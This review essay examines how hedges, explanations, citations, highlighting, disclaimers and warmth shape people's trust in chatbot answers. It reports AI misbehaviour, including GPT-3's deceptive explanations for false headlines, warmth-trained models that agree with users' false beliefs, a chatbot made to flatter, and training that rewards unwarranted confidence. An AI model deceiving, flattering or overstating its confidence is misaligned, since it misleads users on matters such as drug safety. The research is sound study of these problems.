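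One result that doesn't fit neatly is that people in the first-person group were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%). Perhaps seeing hedges on half the answers made people more careful about all of them. People without any AI were as accurate as any other group and faster than those who saw unhedged answers, which is hardly surprising because the AI was no more accurate than chance.

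There is only weak evidence that first-person and impersonal hedges affect people differently. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters because impersonal hedges had weaker effects, but when they compared the two hedging groups directly, the only significant difference was in people's wish to use the system. When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't significant.

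Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with nearly three-quarters of the answers that opened with a first-person hedge, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' data "I'm not sure, maybe it's" persuaded 4%. The tasks differed. Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose yes or no, and several sentences of supporting text followed the hedge. Accepting a doubtful answer can still be the best guess, as it often was in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments.

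Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may read constant hedging as incompetence. They reply that their proposal concerns factual questions, not creative writing, and that in a long answer the chatbot could flag a single doubtful date instead of hedging throughout. This would make hedges less tiresome, but it wouldn't remove the problem shown in the table. The group that saw first-person hedges got more questions right than the group that saw none, but wanted to use the system less. One participant called it "very non-committal". A company that judged its chatbot by how much people wanted to use it would have removed the hedges.

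### Explanations that argue for the answer

Chatbots usually follow an answer with reasons for it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Reasons might help a reader more than length alone, because she can think about them, but they also give her more to take on trust. If an argument needs three independent premises and she gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three are true is only about 0.73.

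In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI system's explanation supports a falsehood. They had 1,192 people in the United States rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then declared each one true or false, and was wrong about half the time. Participants could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdicts, and others also saw explanations by GPT-3.

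A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The researchers did the deceiving by giving GPT-3 a false headline, having it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because", and keeping the better results. Participants would have seen much the same well-argued mistakes if a sincere model had been wrong.

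The claim in the title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, is less secure. Deceptive explanations did move ratings further, by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones, but they had more room to move them. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point when the AI agrees with her, but down by three when it disagrees. If most people started on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations would have moved them further even if both kinds were equally persuasive. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

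One of their examples is also mislabeled. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The statement belongs to the trivia set, and the results above are for headlines, but the error shows how hard it is to write a test of deception without mistakes.

People believed false headlines less (by 0.35 points) when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it wouldn't support its verdict even if it were true, than when it was valid. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), also reports that people found logically invalid explanations less credible. If a chatbot tells the man on warfarin that a herbal remedy is safe with the drug because people have drunk it for centuries, he can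 see without knowing any pharmacology that this doesn't show the combination is safe.

But he shouldn't conclude that the remedy is dangerous. A bad argument for a claim leaves its probability about the same, unless the model argues badly more often when it is wrong. In Danry and colleagues' experiment it didn't, because they chose roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations for both right and wrong verdicts.

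People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. They rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may partly reflect overconfidence. A wrong verdict without an explanation had more influence on people who reported more trust in AI, but adding an explanation had about the same extra effect on them as on everyone else. This fits the idea that an explanation persuades partly through its content, in which case some of the belief it produces isn't alethic trust in the model.

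An earlier experiment suggests that users may not notice the quality of an explanation when they see only one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined they were reporters and judged headlines suggested by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some suggestions came with reasons, some with deliberately false reasons, and some with only a remark that the model had thought carefully. When people rated suggestions one at a time, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how much they agreed with "I trust this assistant". Average agreement was close to 4 out of 5 for each kind.

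When people ranked suggestions side by side, they placed those with reasons above those with only the remark, and those with false reasons below those with genuine ones. The rankings don't show how large these differences are, and they don't measure alethic trust because a headline suggestion is neither true nor false. The result is consistent with the finding about long explanations, since a chatbot normally shows its user one answer with nothing to compare it with. Some participants gave the lack of an explanation as a reason to trust a response, while others gave it as a reason not to.

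In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied whether explanations help a reader judge a prediction. They used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as the readers. A separate program forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris, and the two models estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers suspect that people would be easier to mislead than the models, but they didn't test any people.

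The models were right 36% of the time with the least information, 42% when they also saw statistics about the forecast, and 39% when they saw a written explanation as well. These differences were not significant. However, their average confidence in wrong judgments rose from 3.46 with the least information to 3.90 with both additions. The statistics probably caused most of this increase. Over all judgments, right and wrong, confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 when the models saw the statistics, then to 3.92 when they also saw the explanation, and the second increase was not significant.

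Lukassen and colleagues also gave the models explanations written for the wrong week. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. They may be right, but the differences are tiny, and the effect of the mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance.

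In their last experiment, the researchers fed the forecasting program falsified figures for some weeks, which made those forecasts unreliable, and asked the models which forecasts were reliable. The models caught 30% of the bad forecasts without explanations, but only 15% when given explanations that described the falsified figures as if they made sense. With explanations, they also accepted slightly more of the forecasts from genuine figures, 98.3% against 95.0%. Explanations therefore made the models more likely to accept both kinds of forecast, and the AUROC fell from 0.625 to 0.567. Testing only the forecasts from genuine figures would not have revealed this harm.

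## How citations, accuracy marks and warnings change the estimate

Companies often add aids for judging a chatbot's answer, such as links to sources or a warning that the system can make mistakes. Researchers have also tried marking the parts of an answer that are probably false.

A link can help the man on warfarin in two ways. He can open it and check whether a hospital's website warns against ibuprofen. Even if he doesn't open it, the link is evidence for the answer when the chatbot attaches links to true answers more often than to false ones. If the chatbot attaches three links to every answer, they can help him only if he opens them.

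### Links that people don't open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each type ten questions into a website and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that revealed a web address when someone moved the mouse over it. The addresses came from a web search on the answer for some participants, and were random ones from searches on earlier participants' questions for others.

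Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. ChatGPT had written each answer before the search for citations began, so the citations couldn't have made the answers truer. They raised trust by about 0.4 points, which would have brought it closer to the answers' accuracy only if people had trusted them too little to begin with. The researchers didn't record which answers were true, so we don't know whether people had.

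Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. A valid citation added 0.39 points and a random one added 0.27 fewer, which leaves a gain of about 0.13, small enough to be chance. The gap between valid and random citations is also odd, because the two kinds looked the same until someone moved the mouse over the number, and people did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Earlier checks don't seem to explain the gap, since the researchers found no drop in trust after people checked a random citation. Different people saw the two kinds, so much of the gap may be a difference between the groups. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, so the same doubt applies, though less strongly, to the 0.39-point gain from valid citations.

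People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues think this is because sceptical people check more, which fits an idea drawn from Baier that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Checking could also have lowered trust, since some people found an irrelevant address. When people had checked a random citation, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, no higher than for answers with no citation.

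Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) shows how rarely people open sources in ordinary use. It tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI-written summary, they clicked a traditional search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources.

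The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google showed them more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 53% of searches with at least ten words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types two words may want a particular website and will click through to it, whereas someone who types a long question may need only a one-line answer. People who don't click don't necessarily believe the summary. But in the 99% of visits without a click on a cited source, the sources could affect belief only by being listed.

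Opening a cited link doesn't establish that a statement is true. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that a correctly cited passage can still be false, or misleading out of context.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations. The researchers asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the internet themselves.

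| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| AUROC, treating agreement as a high rating | 0.445 | 0.477 | 0.526 | 0.515 |

The first AUROC is below 0.5 because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's false answers sounded more plausible than its true ones. Explanations increased agreement with both true and false answers. Sources alone increased agreement with true answers and reduced it with false ones, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction.

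Even with sources that were real, relevant and generally accurate, people were barely better than chance at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had sources and didn't open them. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful in general, so opening them may explain only part of that difference.

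Sources also made people more confident in their own answers, whether or not Theta was right. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although only 32% of their answers were correct. 29 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it came without sources. The researchers had decided at random which answers got sources, so a lack of sources was not a sign that an answer was wrong.

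A contradiction inside an explanation is a better sign of error, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. Theta's explanation for the question about Brazil began with "yes", then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. A reader who noticed one could have rejected the answer without knowing any geography.

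Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, and with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. This comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones without checking other sources, but most people either missed the contradictions or accepted the answer anyway. This cue would disappear if developers trained models to write more consistent explanations for the same wrong answers.

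### Highlighting doubtful content or hiding it

A system can estimate how likely each part of an answer is to be true and show readers the result, so they don't have to find the mistakes on their own. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) asked whether it would be better to hide the doubtful parts. They work at IBM, and their 148 participants were IBM employees in 22 countries, a third of them software developers.

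Each participant played a journalist writing about four obscure people, using biographies that ChatGPT had written. On average a biography contained 34 separate claims, and human checkers had labelled 43% of the claims false. One group read the biographies unaltered. The others saw one of four versions, which Do and Geyer illustrate with the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950":

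- **Transparent:** orange highlighting on the doubtful part, "Paris in 1950".
- **Attention:** blue highlighting on the parts judged factual.
- **Opaque:** "[..]" in place of the doubtful part.
- **Ambiguity:** a vaguer claim in its place, so that he moved "to another country in the 1950s".

After each biography, participants rated its quality and judged whether one claim from ChatGPT's original text was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. At the end, they rated the system's ability, benevolence and integrity, which Do and Geyer averaged into a trust score.

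| | Unaltered | Transparent | Attention | Opaque | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Rated correctness (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Rated completeness (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |
| Claims judged correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |

The two versions that hid doubtful content scored significantly higher than the other three for trust and rated correctness. The higher ratings reflected a real difference in accuracy, since nearly half the claims in the other three versions were false and these two had no known errors left. Rated correctness is closer to alethic trust than the trust score is, because the trust score mixes competence with sincerity.

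Participants also judged more claims correctly with the hidden versions than with the transparent one, but this doesn't show that they were better at telling which of the system's statements were true. False claims no longer appeared in the biography, so participants could reject them simply because they found nothing there to support them.

The poor result for orange highlighting is more surprising. Participants could have judged every claim correctly by treating the orange parts as false and everything else as true, but they judged only 66% correctly, less than with the unaltered text (though Do and Geyer don't report that difference as significant). Perhaps some of them misread the orange, since people usually highlight what they want to remember.

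Do and Geyer conclude that hiding content didn't reduce the perceived quality of the answers, because ratings of relevance, conciseness, completeness and coherence didn't differ significantly. But the opaque version had the lowest average rating for completeness, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. The participants had also barely heard of the people in the biographies, so they couldn't know what was missing.

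### When the accuracy scores are wrong

The experiment treated human labels as correct. A chatbot would have to rely on automatic scores, some of which would be wrong.

Suppose an answer contains 60 true claims and 40 false ones, and a scoring program flags 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. If the system hides every flagged claim, 48 true claims and 8 false ones remain. The share of true claims rises from 60% to 86%, but a reader who thinks all the errors are gone will be overconfident by 14 points. The reader also loses 12 true claims without knowing what they were. If the system highlights the flagged claims instead, the reader still has all 60 true ones. He should give a flagged claim a probability of about 0.27, and he can look it up if it matters.

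If the program flagged half of the true claims and half of the false ones at random, hiding the flagged claims would leave 30 true claims and 20 false ones. The answer would be no more accurate, but a reader who knew it had been filtered might trust it more. Mistakes in the scores also needn't be random. If the program scores claims by asking the model again, it won't flag the errors that the model repeats.

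*HoT* (2025) shows how weak an automatic mark can be. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated its confidence in highlighted passages from other models' answers. It gave the top rating to 79.2% of the passages in correct answers and 73.0% of those in incorrect ones. A reader who starts at even odds and sees a top rating on one passage should raise the probability that the answer is correct only to 0.52. Low ratings were rarer but more useful. They made up 6.0% of the ratings in correct answers and 13.8% in incorrect ones, so a low rating should lower the reader's probability from even odds to about 0.30.

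Users may trust a system more just because it displays scores. In an earlier study by some of the same IBM researchers, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying scores raised trust in the model compared with a plain answer. Trust in the model rose among people who had at first doubted the answer and fell among those who had believed it. These changes may not mean that the scores made people's beliefs more accurate, because people who start with extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time regardless.

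Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to flawed or biased systems, or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. They also think medical answers should contain little or no deliberate vagueness. If a chatbot changed "don't take ibuprofen with warfarin" to "some painkillers may need care", the man with the bad back would get a statement that was almost certainly true but of little use to him.

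### A warning on every answer

A notice such as "this system can make mistakes" usually appears with true and false answers alike. It can remind users that the chatbot is sometimes wrong, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Suppose a user gives a chatbot's true answers an average probability of 0.85 and its false ones 0.75, and a warning makes her lower every probability by 0.10. Her probabilities stay in the same order, so her AUROC doesn't change. Whether her calibration improves depends on how often the chatbot is right. If 60 of 100 answers are true, her overall average falls from 0.81 to 0.71, which is closer to the correct figure of 0.60. If 80 are true, it falls from 0.83 to 0.73, which is further from the correct figure of 0.80.

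A warning like this can help users tell true statements from false ones only indirectly, by prompting them to check an answer or read it more carefully. Readers do have some ability to notice errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment on warnings, people rated genuine text as more accurate than text with minor hallucinations, and text with major hallucinations as the least accurate.

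Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three methods on 400 people: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. The participants solved law school logic puzzles and estimated the number of beans in photographed jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. All three methods tended to reduce reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice as well.

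Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between their own answer and the model's, and only on the logic problems. This may be because people can check an argument by working through it again, but can't count beans that are hidden behind others.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research and found that general warnings had the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the methods studied. In one experiment they describe, by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, information about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

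Todkar (2026) suggests in *The Transparency Trap* that a disclaimer can even raise trust, because people take it as a sign of honesty, but the evidence is thin. One of the 52 respondents said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. Respondents rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without, and said how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Their average answer was 3.12 out of 5 without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 with one. Because respondents reported a moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, their answers are weak evidence of the real effect of disclaimers.

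Blanchard and colleagues think more specific warnings are more promising, though there has been little research on them. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three tasks. Such a warning can help users tell true answers from false ones because it applies to only some answers.

The electrician on warfarin might use a chatbot that is right 90% of the time about wiring and 60% of the time about herbal remedies. A notice that appeared only under the herbal answers and gave the 60% figure would let him lower the probability he assigns to those answers alone. If he had been giving every answer the same probability, his AUROC over 100 answers on each subject would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, although he still couldn't tell which herbal answers were wrong.

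## Whether seeming human, warm or well-meaning makes a model more believed

A friend's goodwill is some evidence that what she tells us is true. If she cares whether we get better, she is less likely to lie about a medicine and more likely to look it up before she answers. A chatbot can also show signs of goodwill. It can call itself "I", speak in a pleasant voice and express sympathy about a bad back. If users read these signs as they would a friend's, their trust in the chatbot's apparent intentions will affect how much they believe its answers.

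One hypothesis is that users believe a chatbot to the extent that it seems competent, and its apparent goodwill makes no difference. The other is that apparent goodwill or sincerity makes them believe it more, even when it seems no more competent. The second could be true of rational users. If someone thinks a chatbot knows its subject but might mislead her, the formula that splits a source's accuracy by sincerity implies that she should believe it more once she is convinced it is sincere. She would be mistaken, though, to take a warm manner as proof of sincerity.

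### Warmth and competence varied separately

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, come close to a direct test. They instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and minimal, medium or maximal competence, in all nine combinations. Each of 58 people had two exchanges with every combination, on a topic such as biology or relationship advice, and rated each combination on seven-point scales.

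Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased rated trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Nearly all of the increase from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so people may have been marking down a cold chatbot more than rewarding a friendly one. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed (1.3 points), so a chatbot can come to seem much more human while gaining only a little trust. Competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

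Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood how the user felt. When it appeared to share the feeling, it seemed more human, but trust didn't change detectably. Understanding someone's feelings is arguably a kind of competence, so this result fits the first hypothesis fairly well.

The small effect of warmth favours the second hypothesis, but people don't seem to have inferred honesty from goodwill and truth from honesty. If they had, warmth would have increased their trust in a competent chatbot more than in an incompetent one, because an incompetent source is often wrong even when it is sincere. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign of such a difference. Perhaps people rated a chatbot more highly just because they liked it. The ratings also measured trust in general, so a person might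 have trusted a warm chatbot more because she expected it to treat her kindly, without thinking its claims about biology any more likely to be true.

In a cleaner experiment, researchers would tell participants that a chatbot had got 90% of similar questions right, vary only the chatbot's friendliness, and ask for the probability that each answer was true. The participants would already know the accuracy, so any effect of friendliness on their estimates would be a mistake.

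### Attributed intelligence and attributed feelings

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured how people used advice as well as how much trust they reported. They asked 410 American adults to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

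The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. This advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and 62% of it was correct, about the same as the participants' own first answers. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

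People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, by 0.31 percentage points per rating point, while those who attributed more experience to it took its advice less often, by 1.04 percentage points per rating point. The 1.04 figure probably overstates the relation for a typical participant. The analysis let the two ratings interact, so unless the researchers centred them first, the figure applies to someone who rated ChatGPT's intelligence at zero. At the average intelligence rating, the published figures imply a decrease of roughly 0.45 points, but they are rounded, so this estimate is imprecise.

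This supports the first hypothesis, with some reservations. The researchers didn't assign anyone to believe that ChatGPT was intelligent or had feelings, so other differences between people may explain the results. For example, people who used companion chatbots more often tended to credit ChatGPT with more consciousness and to take less of its advice. Whether people switched answers also depends on how sure they were of their first one. Experience also isn't the same as goodwill. Resentment was one of the ten states, and a being that can feel guilt or resentment might be a worse adviser on populations.

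People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take more of it (−0.10). Reported trust alone would have suggested that seeming conscious makes a chatbot more persuasive.

Relying on how competent a model seems doesn't guarantee good estimates of its accuracy either. People's opinions of ChatGPT's intelligence had no detectable relation to the accuracy of the advice it gave them on the quiz. Those opinions came from something other than its performance on the quiz, though people had little chance to learn from that performance, because they got no feedback and the accuracy of the advice may not have varied much.

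### A voice and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) varied how a simulated chatbot presented its answers but kept the answers the same. They had 2,165 American adults ask it 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and half of the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read it aloud.

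People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the chatbot as more human-like, though by less than one point on a 25-point scale. The word "I" had no overall effect on either rating. Relative to its average effect across the five topics, it raised judged accuracy for medication and lowered it for careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the chatbot sound like an expert on drugs but made its career advice sound like mere opinion, an explanation they came up with after seeing the results.

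The medication questions resemble the one the man on warfarin asked. One was whether to take the epilepsy drug Topamax with the painkiller Tylenol. The chatbot answered that there were no reported interactions and told the user to consult a healthcare provider. Starting that answer with "I" adds no information about the drugs, so it gives a reader no reason to find the answer more accurate. Neither does hearing the answer spoken, since the voice read out the same text that the other participants saw.

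Cohn and colleagues also report that medication answers seemed less risky when the system used "I". But they asked people how risky it would be if the system had got the information wrong. That measures how harmful people thought a mistake would be, not how likely they thought it was, so the result isn't evidence that they believed the answers more. Neither the voice nor "I" had an overall effect on whether people said they would check an answer elsewhere.

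*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, among 1,530 adults, the voice raised judged accuracy and the use of "I" had no overall effect. The design is so similar that some participants may be the same, so this may not be an independent replication. Adults aged 18 to 26 rated the answers as less accurate than older adults did, but the voice had a similar effect on every generation.

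Later papers have sometimes overstated what the experiment showed about the word "I". *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites the experiment among the evidence that first-person pronouns increase credibility and lower perceived risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more accurately describes the effects as limited and sometimes opposing. The experiment was a weak test of first-person speech, because the same short opening appeared 20 times and people may have stopped reading it. Kim and colleagues' study of hedges also found little evidence that the first person has a special effect.

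Colombatto and Cohn both found that seeming human doesn't always increase trust. Their results appear to conflict over people who see the system as more human-like. In Cohn's data, those people rated it as much more trustworthy, while in Colombatto's, people who credited ChatGPT with more feelings took less of its advice. Much of the conflict probably comes from the measures. Cohn's human-likeness score included a rating of competence, so it was bound to rise with trust to some extent. Colombatto's participants also *reported* more trust when they thought ChatGPT was more conscious. Cohn assigned the voice at random, so it remains the best evidence that a human-like cue can raise judged accuracy, but it may have worked by making the system seem more competent rather than better intentioned.

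### Whether warmth is evidence of truth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that making existing models warmer made them less accurate. If warmth makes people believe a chatbot more, this result suggests that greater accuracy doesn't justify the extra trust. They define warmth as how far a model's output leads users to infer positive intent, so their experiment concerns how well-meaning a model seems rather than how cheerful it sounds.

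Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on the rewritten replies. They tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions.

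Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false opinions to the questions. For example, when a user said he was feeling down and thought the Earth was flat, an original model corrected him, while a warm one sympathised and agreed.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
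| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from separate analyses, so the small differences among the last three rows mean little. The 10 to 30 extra points mentioned in the abstract must refer to particular models and conditions, since the overall average is lower.

A warm chatbot may therefore be least reliable when a user most wants sympathy. If the man with the bad back writes that he is miserable and that one ibuprofen surely can't hurt, he has given the chatbot both a false belief and an emotion. He would do better to ask only whether the two drugs are safe together, without saying how he feels or what he hopes to hear.

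Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain the warm models' extra errors. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, had an effect similar to that of warm fine-tuning, but weaker and less consistent. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

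So the warm models mostly kept their knowledge but used it less well. If models have beliefs at all, agreeing with a user that the Earth is flat looks more like a loss of sincerity than of competence. In that case, a model can seem better intentioned while becoming less honest. But flattery can't explain all of the lost accuracy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user had expressed no opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind and that models learn the two habits together, but they leave the cause open.

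Their results give a user reason to trust a warmth-trained model less than the plain version of the same model. If the plain version is right 80% of the time and warmth training lowers its accuracy by 7 percentage points, she should give each of the warm version's answers about a 73% chance of being true. The results don't imply that every warm chatbot is less accurate than every cold one. A friendly chatbot built on this year's best model will probably be more accurate than a curt one built on a model from 2023. The researchers also didn't test whether a single chatbot's warmer answers are false more often than its plainer ones, so their results don't show that a user should treat warmth in a particular reply as a warning sign.

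### Flattery that users notice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 50 people ordinary ChatGPT and another 50 a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Each participant guessed the answer to a factual question, such as the month Napoleon died, then consulted the chatbot and gave a final answer. For two further questions, they could use the chatbot again or answer on their own.

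With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of the 50 used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 with the flattering version. Carro concludes that flattery reduces trust, whether or not people can find out that the answers are wrong.

The second part of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Carro revealed the correct answers to half of each group. Among people with the flattering chatbot, only those who had seen the answers reported significantly less trust on a questionnaire than before. Yet of the 16 people who followed the flattering chatbot throughout without seeing the answers, 15 described it as unreliable or inaccurate, and most of them blamed its habit of agreeing. Following a flattering chatbot is therefore weak evidence of trust, because people who keep a first guess that the chatbot endorses count as following it even if they ignored it completely.

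Carro admits that the flattery was also very obvious. Many participants attributed it to the custom version or to the instructions they had to type in, and 38% said they would use language models again under different conditions, such as with ordinary ChatGPT. They seem to have lowered their trust in this chatbot rather than in language models in general, which is a sensible response to a fault someone added deliberately.

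Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied compliments and agreement independently in an experiment with 224 people. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. Adapting made the complimentary chatbot seem less trustworthy and less authentic, but it made the neutral one seem more so. People probably suspected the agreement when it came with compliments and took it as independent judgment when the tone was neutral.

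### Flattery that users miss

A user who doesn't notice that a chatbot is flattering her can become much too confident, as Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose a question has two possible answers, she is 60% sure of hers, and the chatbot agrees. If she thinks that it is right 90% of the time and that it formed its view independently, her confidence should rise to 93%. But if it agrees with everybody, its agreement is no evidence at all, and she should have stayed at 60%, so missing the flattery has made her overconfident by 33 percentage points.

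Unnoticed flattery also distorts a user's estimate of a chatbot's reliability if she judges it by how often it agrees with her, because a chatbot that always agrees will seem always right. On subjects where she has no opinion for it to echo, its answers could be better or worse than when it was agreeing with her.

A user who notices that a chatbot tends to agree with people can still learn from it, mainly when it disagrees. Suppose it agrees with 98% of users' correct opinions and 80% of their mistaken ones. If a user is 60% confident in an opinion, the chatbot's agreement should raise her confidence to only 65%. Its disagreement should lower her confidence to 13%, because it rarely disagrees with users who are right.

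Carro's and Sun's results don't settle which of the two hypotheses is true. People who notice a chatbot flattering them may believe it less because they think it is insincere, as the second hypothesis predicts. But a chatbot that flatters is also wrong more often, so people who cared only about accuracy would lower their trust in it just as much.

### Whether training rewards the appearance of sincerity

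DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, makes them seem more sincere than their evidence warrants. In this method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. According to DeVilling, the people comparing answers prefer fluent and complete ones and mark down "I don't know", so the chatbot learns to sound as if it knows, whether or not it has grounds for what it states.

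DeVilling calls the result a "polite liar", although what the paper describes is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense rather than lying. The proposed remedy is to reward answers whose confidence is in proportion to the evidence for them:

Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence

A value near 1 means the two match, and a value well above 1 means the wording claims too much. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure the denominator, and offers the ratio as a description of what training should aim for.

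The paper is conceptual and, as DeVilling acknowledges, reports no experiments. Its evidence is a few short exchanges with chatbots. In one, a model with no access to a clock gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm. In another, a model explains how to use a software library that doesn't exist. DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over doctors' replies, without a separate check of which were accurate. None of this evidence compares a model before and after training on human preferences. A model trained only to predict text can also invent a library, so the examples don't show that preference training caused the problem.

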